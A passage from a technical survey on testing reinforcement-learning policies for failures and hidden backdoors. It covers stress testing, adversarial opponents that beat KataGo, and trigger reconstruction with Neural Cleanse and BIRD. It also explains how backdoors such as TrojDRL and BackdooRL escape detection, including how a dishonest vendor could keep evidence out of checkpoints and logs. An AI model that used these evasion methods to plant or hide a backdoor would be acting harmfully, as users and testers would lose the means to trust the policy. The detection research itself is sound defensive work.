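A classifier then learns which groups tend to appear in episodes that end in an unsafe state. A genetic algorithm that works on episodes uses the classifier's prediction as a fitness score. Its crossover step joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another where both pass through the same group of states, because two episodes rarely pass through exactly the same state. Since the two states are only similar, the policy might never produce the joined episode, so a tester has to run the policy again to confirm the failure.

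On Cart Pole and Mountain Car (the valley task), STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. Both tasks are small, and the method works only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, so it could not test the walker, whose motor speeds are continuous. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as suitable for testers who have the training data but not full access to the policy. Lin and colleagues classify it as white-box, which seems more accurate because it uses the policy's Q-values.

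### Reference runs and boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the Super Mario Bros. fuzzer described earlier, also presents a search that needs no training log. It begins with a depth-first search that solves the task in the simulator without the policy, trying one action after another. When Mario falls into a pit, the search backs up and tries a different action. When the search reaches the goal, the remaining path forms the reference run. The boundary states are the states on this path where some other action led to a dead end.

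In a small example from the paper, the reference run goes from s₀ through s₁, s₆ and s₇ to s₁₀. The search had to backtrack at s₁ and s₇, so these are the boundary states. A test replays the reference actions up to s₁ or s₇ and then lets the policy take over. The method chooses tests by closeness to danger in the environment, without using the policy's behaviour.

These tests also help with the oracle problem. The reference run shows a safe way to continue from each boundary state, so if the game is deterministic and the policy dies from there, the failure was avoidable and counts as a bug. But the policy might never reach that state on its own, which would make the bug less urgent. The search also has to solve the task itself, which is feasible in a game with a few buttons but much harder for the walker, whose states and actions are continuous.

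### Starting with the hardest tasks

PRT, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses human knowledge of the task to find failures. In Cart Pole, for instance, a pole that starts at a larger angle is harder to balance. PRT tries the hardest starts first and spreads the remaining tests evenly. It chooses the numbers that define the starting condition one at a time, placing each new test in one of the largest gaps between earlier tests. This favours the edges of the range. If the range is 0 to 1 and earlier tests are at 0.3 and 0.8, their midpoint is 0.25 from the nearest earlier test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so PRT targets 0. If the hardest starts are in the middle, as Lin and colleagues assumed for Mountain Car, a simple formula swaps the middle and the edges.

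They tested policies that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, considerably less often than the policies in Kang and colleagues' comparison. They also measured how many tests it took to find the first failure. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
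| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion-based | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, every fuzzer needed more tests than random testing. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earned the same return, so the return could not guide the search. MDPFuzz did best on Mountain Car, where low returns surround the failures. But Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starts from which the policy succeeded, and apparently did not count those runs. At that policy's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have about a 67% chance of finding a failure.

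PRT's advantage on the humanoid is less certain. The policy failed 112 times in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average to find a failure, not the 1,261 measured in 20 runs. Compared with 890, PRT needed about 41% fewer tests, rather than 58% fewer. A humanoid starting state has 47 numbers, so the range of starting states has about 140 trillion corners. These are supposedly the hardest cases, and PRT can try only a tiny fraction of them.

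Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of policies trained with three algorithms in each of the three smaller tasks. With all three algorithms, many failures formed blocks in the regions the researchers had expected to be difficult. Others were scattered elsewhere, and PRT could find those only by spreading its tests evenly.

### The signal from a dormant backdoor

All these searches need some sign of danger before they reach a failure. A dormant backdoor gives a useful sign only in special cases.

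| Search | What guides it | What the tester needs | When a backdoor would attract the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, Indago | Similarity to starts that failed in training | Starts and results from training | The trigger is part of the start, and the log records its effect as a failure |
| DreamTest | Failures in simulated episodes | A step-by-step training log | The same case, because the model learns the policy's actions from the log and never runs the final policy |
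| STARLA | Groups of states that often precede failures | Training episodes and Q-values | The training episodes include triggered failures |
| Boundary states | Nearby danger in the environment | A simulator that can return to earlier states | The trigger happens to appear near such a danger |
| PRT | Difficulty of the task | Knowledge of the task | The trigger happens to be among the hard starts |

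A failure predictor can make a backdoor harder to find. In the example with steep starts, suppose the trigger is a rare start that the predictor rates as ordinary. The tester accepts it with probability 0.001, while the average acceptance probability is 0.00299, so the trigger appears in the tests about a third as often as under random testing. If the tester runs only the start rated most dangerous out of 10,000, the trigger will almost never appear. This is another reason to keep some random tests.

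Earlier checkpoints, the versions of a policy saved during training, would reveal only some backdoors. In the lava grid world, the trigger is part of the starting layout. If the attacker poisoned training from early on, the log would show the policy walking into the lava whenever the cross was present, and a predictor could learn this. But the log would have to record these episodes as failures, and they would look like successes if they were scored with the attacker's altered reward.

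The pixel patch in TrojDRL differs because it is not part of the starting condition. Intermediate checkpoints would probably respond to the patch, since the attack poisons the data throughout training, but they would play normally until a tester showed it to them. A complete log of the training images would contain the patch, so the tester could search the log for a small pattern that coincides with unusual rewards. Uesato and colleagues' predictor and Indago would miss the patch because they learn only from the starting condition and the result.

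A dishonest vendor can also keep the evidence out of the checkpoints. BackdooRL trains its final network to imitate recordings of a normal policy and a losing one, so the vendor could hand over only the normal policy's checkpoints. The vendor could also add the backdoor at the very end of training, or delete the poisoned episodes from the log. Checkpoints are therefore more useful against someone who tampered with a vendor's training than against a dishonest vendor.

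A tester who receives only the finished policy has no checkpoints or training log, so they can't use any of the failure predictors as published. They can still use PRT and boundary-state testing. They could also train some weak policies in the same environment and learn a failure predictor from those. This may work for natural failures, since Lin and colleagues found that differently trained policies often fail in the same regions. It would not help with a backdoor, because the tester's own policies would not contain it.

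The same limits apply to robot foundation policies, which are large networks trained on many tasks and then adapted by other developers. The starting condition is a whole scene, including the objects, their positions and the lighting. A search that varies the scene and uses the robot's failures as feedback can find, for example, that the robot drops cups in dim light. But if the trigger is a particular red mug, the search has to include that mug among its objects, and results from scenes with other mugs may not help the search find it.

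## Searching over disturbances during an episode

Most of the searches described so far choose only how an episode starts. A deployed policy also encounters disturbances during the episode, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind and other agents' moves, and a search can choose these at every step. With only ten possible gusts per step, a 50-step episode has 10⁵⁰ possible wind sequences. That is too many to try them all, so the search needs some measure of how close each run came to failing.

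### Robustness as a signed margin

Engineers who test cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft) often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how measurements should behave over time. A requirement's robustness in a particular run is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

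For the requirement "stay more than 2 m from the obstacle", with d_t as the distance at step t, the robustness is

ρ = min (d_t − 2), over all steps t

Suppose the minimum safe distance is 2 m and the closest distances in three runs are 5, 2.4 and 1.7 m. The margins are then 3, 0.4 and −0.3 m. A crash flag would not distinguish the first two runs, but their margins show that the second came much closer to a violation. An optimiser can therefore make small changes to the disturbances in the second run and keep those that lower the margin, repeating this to move towards a violation.

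Longer requirements combine margins by taking minimums and maximums:

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A holds at every step | Smallest margin of A over the run |
| A holds at some step | Largest margin of A over the run |
| A and B | Smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | Larger of the two margins |
| Not A | Margin of A with the sign reversed |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines falsification as the search for an initial state and an input signal that make the run violate the requirement. Testers usually search by minimising ρ and stop when it falls below zero. The minimums and maximums in ρ create kinks, and a complicated simulator adds many local minima, so most methods do not rely on derivatives.

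The choice of units can also steer the optimiser towards the wrong requirement. Suppose the car must also stay below 30 m/s, and in one run it comes within 2.4 m of the obstacle and reaches 27 m/s. The margins are 0.4 and 3, so the combined robustness is 0.4 and the optimiser works on the distance. If the simulator recorded distance in centimetres, that margin would be 40, the combined robustness would be 3, and the optimiser would work on the speed instead. Testers can avoid this by rescaling the margins before combining them.

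*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains an agent to choose each input after seeing how the system has responded so far, whereas an optimiser that treats the whole disturbance sequence as a list of numbers ignores the order of events. The paper focuses on requirements that must hold throughout the run. The robustness of such a requirement is the smallest margin during the run, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the designer has to turn the margin into a reward for each step. With a reward of e^(−margin), for example, margins of 3, 0.4 and −0.3 would give rewards of 0.05, 0.67 and 1.35, so the most dangerous moments would contribute most to the sum.

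### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimises robustness may find failures that hardly matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that failures are almost always possible in many fields, because an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. If p(x_t | s_t) is the probability density of disturbance x_t in state s_t, the search maximises

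p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all steps, subject to the run ending in failure

For example, suppose the wind on a drone follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently at each step. In a ten-step episode, the drone crashes after either a single gust of 5 with no other wind or ten gusts of 1. Compared with no wind, each gust lowers the logarithm of the density by half its square, which totals 12.5 for the single gust and 5 for the ten smaller ones. The ten small gusts are e^7.5, or about 1,800, times as likely, so a developer should worry about them first.

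Lee and colleagues treat this search as a decision problem of its own. The agent is now the tester, its actions are the disturbances, and its environment is the simulator with the tested system inside. Its reward is

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if the episode ends without one, where d is the miss distance, or how far the run was from failing
- log p(x_t | s_t) at every earlier step, which penalises improbable disturbances

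Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest return. The miss distance guides the search before it finds a failure.

The failure reward, R_E, has to be large enough that a failure earns a higher return than a near miss. Suppose R_E is 0, one run fails with log-likelihoods that sum to −20, and another misses by 10 m with log-likelihoods that sum to −5. Their returns are −20 and −15, so maximizing return would favor the near miss. With R_E = 100, the failing run's return rises to 80, while the near miss stays at −15.

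### Solving the tester's decision problem

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. The search cannot access the simulator's internal state, so it controls only the random number generator. Each branch of the tree is a random seed that determines the disturbance at that step. Replaying the same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point without saving or reading the state.

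At a point it has visited N times, the search chooses the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average return from that branch so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches with few tries. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the episode with random disturbances and uses the result to update Q along the path. The number of branches at each point can grow only as 0.5 × N^0.85, or about 25 after 100 visits. Without this limit, the search would keep trying new random seeds and never learn which of the old ones were any good.

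Random seeds have no meaningful order, so this search cannot make a promising gust slightly stronger and can only try another seed. A deep reinforcement learning agent can instead output the disturbance itself and learn from similar ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently.

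### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the search needs only black-box access, so it would work the same way on a trained policy.

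Each search began from a fixed encounter and varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random testing with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues started from encounters that were likely to become dangerous and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an accident rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

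In some of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilots' five-second delay, so an instruction to climb reached the pilot who was now below. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the systems exchanged contradictory messages in pairs and instructed all three pilots to fly at the same climb rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

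Many of the other failures required strange flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard in the wrong direction before obeying an instruction. Lee and colleagues say that some sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the model leaves out the warnings pilots receive before the first instruction. Which failure is most likely therefore depends on the disturbance model. The densities they report, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one failure, can help compare runs but are not accident probabilities.

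They also built the differential check into the search. Two simulators, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, receive the same random seeds, and the reward is higher for runs in which only the tested system fails. This avoids wasting effort on collisions that neither system could prevent. From 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. The search kept up to ten runs per encounter, so the counts of separate encounters, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, may be more informative.

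### Rare events split into levels

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but does not estimate how often failures happen. Multilevel splitting does this by breaking one rare event into several more common ones. With levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0 for the robustness ρ, the formula in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) becomes

P(ρ < 0) = P(ρ < L₁) × P(ρ < L₂ | ρ < L₁) × … × P(ρ < 0 | ρ < L_{K−1})

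Suppose the levels for the car are margins of 8, 5, 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 m. If 10% of runs get below the first level, and 10% of those that reach each level go on to the next, the probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester gets this figure by multiplying six estimates of 0.1, and never has to estimate a smaller probability directly.

The tester usually doesn't know in advance where to put the levels. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), which uses splitting to test driving systems, sets them during the search by discarding a fixed fraction of the runs each time. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with temporal-logic requirements. A version with 1,000 runs would work as follows:

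1. Simulate 1,000 runs and record the smallest margin in each.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them sets the next level.
3. Replace the other 900. For each, copy a surviving run up to the moment it passed the level, then continue with new random disturbances.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that passed.

For six levels, this takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs, many of them only partial. If the runs at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and random testing would need about 18.5 million episodes to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same run share a beginning, so they are not independent.

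Unlike importance sampling, splitting does not require weights for each test or a model of where the failures are. It can also follow several kinds of failure at once, as long as some runs of each kind survive every level. But suppose a car usually fails by drifting slowly towards the obstacle, and occasionally by staying 20 m away until it suddenly swerves. The first level would discard almost every run heading for a swerve. The estimate approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows, but 1,000 runs could miss the swerves completely, making the estimate too low.

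### Small errors in what the policy observes

Disturbances can also be limited to the policy's observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this with an adversary ν that shows the policy a false state, ν(s), instead of the true state s. The adversary can choose only from a set B(s), such as all observations in which no reading is off by more than 0.05. A limit like this restricts the search to errors small enough to be plausible or hard to notice.

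Small errors can have a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose the walker's policy calculated a motor speed as a weighted sum of its 24 readings, with each weight either 0.2 or −0.2. An adversary who shifts every reading by 0.05 in the worst direction changes the speed by 24 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. Shifts of the same size in random directions typically change it by only about 0.05, because most of them cancel. Real policies are not weighted sums, but a tester with white-box access can use the gradient to find which way to shift each reading for the most effect.

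The error that changes the current action most is not necessarily the one that leads to the worst episode. Pang and colleagues' driving policy, for example, recovered from occasional violent steering errors. An adversary that plans ahead could instead nudge the car gradually towards the edge of the road, and make the large error there. For a fixed policy π, the lowest return such an adversary can cause from state s satisfies

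V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Choosing the false observation ŝ is again an ordinary decision problem, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, then alternates between training the policy and the adversary to make the policy more robust.

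*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy under such an attack as a different policy, because the same true states now lead to different actions. A tester is therefore searching for the worst policy that small input errors can produce. Whether that policy's failures matter in practice depends on what could cause the errors. In a single step, the chance that 24 random errors all have the worst sign is 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Sensor noise is unlikely to do this repeatedly, but an attacker with access to the sensors could. A single perturbation that works in many states can also look like a planted trigger, even if nobody planted one.

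### Opponents that exploit a Go program

In a two-player game, the disturbances can be an opponent's legal moves. A tester can keep the policy fixed and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent doesn't need to play well against anyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

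KataGo is still very hard to beat in ordinary play. When the professional Shin Jin-seo became the first human to officially beat it in July 2026, he started with a two-stone handicap, according to Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026).

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Like KataGo, the adversary used tree search, but it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. This required the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights or gradients.

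The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo could have saved by defending it earlier.

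| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last result comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Even so, more search does not fix the problem, since 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. The adversary used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

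The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it did not win by being a better Go player. The ring weakness does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

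These are natural failures. Many players had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either weakness. Random testing against normal opponents would have been unlikely to find the ring, because a sensible opponent has little reason to play towards it.

### New attacks on the repaired programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that involved such rings. The original adversary soon stopped beating the updated network, winning none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

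Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's practice on ring positions, which by then included more examples. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which the victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved victim. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines local patterns to represent the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new adversaries fared. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

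| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
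| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks all use rings, though the size of the ring and the stones around it differ. A human can handle these variations about equally well, but the defended networks did not generalise from the old rings to the new ones.

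The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it almost never won when that program searched more. The nine rounds covered only a few attacks, because finding them took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods would allow practice against many more attacks, which might eventually produce a robust program.

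The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge positions it does not create. None of the three defences removed the ring weakness, and testing with only the old adversary would have made each defence look much better than it was.

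### Warnings on the way to failure

These searches all work best when some signal gets worse gradually before a failure. A falsifier uses the margin, adaptive stress testing uses the miss distance, and splitting requires enough runs to pass each level. An adversary that changes observations benefits if even small errors lower the return.

The Go results show that the search signal need not come from the tested policy's own estimates. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often fell only one move before the capture. A search for positions where this estimate was low would have had little warning. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

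Wang and colleagues also made the adversary's opponent stronger in stages. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search, and moved on to stronger versions when it won often enough. They then increased the amount of search. A randomly initialised adversary trained only against the final version would have lost almost every game and had little to learn from. KataGo's training method also helped. It teaches the network to predict who will control each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost.

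A dormant backdoor may offer no such path, as in searches over starting conditions. Suppose a drone's policy has a backdoor that activates after six particular gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. A given sequence of six gusts has a one-in-a-million chance of activating it, the same as in the splitting example. If the drone flew slightly closer to an obstacle after each correct gust, splitting with six levels could find the trigger in a few thousand runs. But if the drone flies normally until the sixth gust, runs with five correct gusts look the same as the rest, so splitting has no basis for selecting them. The same problem arises when the trigger consists of an opponent's actions.

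## Reconstructing a patch trigger by optimisation

A patch trigger may not change the action a policy chooses until the patch is nearly complete, but a faint version can still raise the probability of the attacker's action from, say, 1% to 3%. A tester with white-box access can measure this rise and adjust the pixels to increase it. This makes trigger reconstruction an optimisation problem, which researchers first tackled for image classifiers.

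### The smallest patch that forces each label

A backdoored classifier gives the same label to every image that contains the trigger. For example, it might identify anyone with a certain symbol on their face as Bill Gates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the smallest patch that forces each label. In a clean classifier, a single patch that turns every image into a given label usually has to be large, because it has to outweigh whatever each image shows. In a backdoored classifier, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough for the attacker's label. The test has three steps:

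1. Choose a label y and search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give this label to almost every clean image.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches and flag any label whose patch is abnormally small.

A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The patched image is x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ, and the search chooses m and Δ to minimise

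ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how much the size of the patch matters. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. It is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 4.6 at 1%. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can follow the gradient and shrink the patch gradually. During the search, the program adjusts λ so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

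The third step gives each label an anomaly index:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. One or two extreme labels barely affect it, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In one backdoored classifier for 43 traffic signs, the median size was 64.5 and the denominator was 13.2. The patch for one label had a size of 16.1, so its index was (64.5 − 16.1)/13.2, or about 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags small patches with an index above 2.

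Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored classifier and below 2 for every clean one. The method also identified the attacker's label each time, although in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels. Testing that classifier took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that abandons unpromising labels early.

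The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some differed greatly from the originals:

| Classifier | Size of the attacker's patch | Size of the reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

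In the last two classifiers, the reconstructed patch was even in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues say the differences arise because a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor does not need. A search can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's pattern.

### Why actions are harder than labels

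The obvious way to apply Neural Cleanse to a policy is to treat each action as a label. The tester collects observations from ordinary runs and, for each action, looks for the smallest patch that makes the policy take it. Chen and colleagues, who developed BIRD, tried this with Neural Cleanse and a newer classifier method called Pixel. Both methods did poorly in every scenario where they could use them.

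One reason is that a wrong action, unlike a wrong label, is not always a failure. In Breakout, TrojDRL's patch had to stay visible for many frames to make the policy lose a life. Many actions are also nearly interchangeable. While the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle, a small step up or down makes little difference, so a clean policy may favour one action so slightly that a small patch can change its choice. Several of Pong's six actions move the paddle in the same way. Neural Cleanse would flag a small patch that switches between two of these, even though the switch has no effect on the game.

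Comparing patch sizes is also less reliable when a policy has few actions. The traffic-sign classifier has 43 patch sizes from which to calculate a normal range, but Pong has only six. The two-legged walker has no list of actions, because its motor speeds are continuous.

The method can also miss backdoors that have no target action. In the TrojDRL variant of this kind, the patch ruins the agent's performance without consistently forcing any one action, so searching for the smallest patch that forces each action may not find it.

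### Following the value network

BIRD, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, looks for a pattern that makes the policy choose actions its value network rates highly. It maximises

Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a)

where Δ is now a change added to the observation, ρ(s) is how often the policy visits state s, π(a | s + Δ) is the probability that it chooses action a after the change, and Q is the return that the value network predicts. The tester does not need to know the trigger, the target action or the false rewards.

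Maximising the predicted return can find a harmful trigger because the attacker's false rewards also train the value network. For example, suppose a policy normally scores one point every 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. An average state is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points. When the patch is visible during training, the target action earns 1 point and play continues from a state worth about 5, so the value network learns to predict 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Any other action loses 1 point, so the network learns to predict −1 + 4.95 = 3.95.

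The patch therefore raises the predicted return from 5 to 5.95 if the policy takes the target action, as the poisoned training taught it to do. The patch also raises the predicted return in the variant without a target action, because there the attacker rewards every action taken while the patch is visible.

For a clean policy, by contrast, Chen and colleagues argue that the search will find either a pattern that guides the policy to better actions or one that has little effect. But this is not guaranteed, because the value network also receives the altered observation. In Breakout, for example, a pattern that looked like a second ball in a good position could raise the predicted return while drawing the paddle away from the real ball.

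### Keeping the pattern small and compact

Without further limits, the search tends to produce noise spread over the whole image. BIRD therefore subtracts two penalties from the objective, each multiplied by a weight:

- size: Σ |Δ_ij|
- roughness: Σ (Δ_{i+1,j} − Δ_ij)² + Σ (Δ_{i,j+1} − Δ_ij)²

Here i and j are a pixel's row and column. Suppose the pattern changes nine pixels by 1 each. The size penalty is 9 wherever the pixels are. If they form a 3 × 3 square away from the edge of the image, changed pixels meet unchanged ones in 12 places, so the roughness is 12. Nine isolated pixels have four such places each, so the roughness is 36. The search therefore tends towards a solid patch, which most attackers have also used because it is easy to place in the physical world.

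These penalties build in assumptions about the trigger. A smooth pattern makes sense in an image, but a trigger need not be smooth across the walker's observation, where neighbouring numbers can be as different as the hull's vertical speed and the angle of a hip.

BIRD does not adjust the pixels directly. It learns a probability distribution for the change in each pixel and takes the average at the end, which gives less noisy results. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a change has to lie between −1 and 1. The Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, so BIRD draws a number p from it and uses 2p − 1 as the change. It fixes the distribution's first parameter at α and sets the second to α + e, which leaves only e to learn for each pixel. The average change is then

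−e / (2α + e)

With α = 2, for example, e = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged on average, e = 6 changes it by −0.6 and e = −1.5 changes it by +0.6. A network calculates e from the current observation, so the pattern can in principle move or change shape during an episode.

The search uses REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for training policies, and treats the choice of pattern as an action:

1. Draw patterns from the current distributions and add them to observations from the policy's runs.
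2. Let the policy choose its actions, score them with the value network and subtract the penalties.
3. Adjust the distributions to make the patterns with high scores more likely, and repeat.

Chen and colleagues use REINFORCE instead of calculating gradients through the value network, to avoid patterns that fool this network without changing what the policy does. This may make such patterns harder to find, but it does not rule them out, because REINFORCE still steers the search towards any pattern that raises the score. Such a pattern would not cause a false alarm, since the next stage measures real rewards, but the search could settle on it and miss the trigger.

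### Measuring the loss of reward

To decide whether a pattern is a trigger, BIRD runs the policy in the clean environment with and without it. The reward-reduction score is

φ = (average reward with the pattern − average reward without it) / η_max

where η_max is the largest possible difference in reward in that environment. A score near −1 means that the pattern destroys the policy's performance, and a score near 0 means that it has little effect. BIRD adds the pattern at every step and reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, because a tester usually has no clean policies with which to calibrate it.

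This score measures the harm that a backdoor is meant to cause, whereas the size of the patch does not. The attackers' own triggers should pass the threshold, so they also provide a check on it. The table uses the average results that Chen and colleagues report for nine scenarios and takes η_max to be the policy's normal score or winning rate. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams of agents, here in a battle game. The last three scenarios use BackdooRL, in which the trigger is an opponent's behaviour.

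| Scenario | Without the trigger | With the trigger | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | −0.97 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | −0.97 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | −0.99 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | −0.92 |
| QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | −0.91 |
| COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | −0.99 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | −0.69 |
| Sumo wrestling | 28.9% | 11.2% | −0.61 |
| Race between ant-like bodies | 49.7% | 22.5% | −0.55 |

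All six patch triggers pass the threshold, but none of the opponents' triggers do. To flag a backdoor triggered by an opponent, BIRD must find a pattern that does more damage than the attacker's trigger. This is possible because BIRD distorts what the policy observes about its opponent at every step, while the attacker's trigger lasts only a few steps. But such a pattern is weaker evidence of a backdoor, since a clean policy might also lose if it never saw its opponent correctly.

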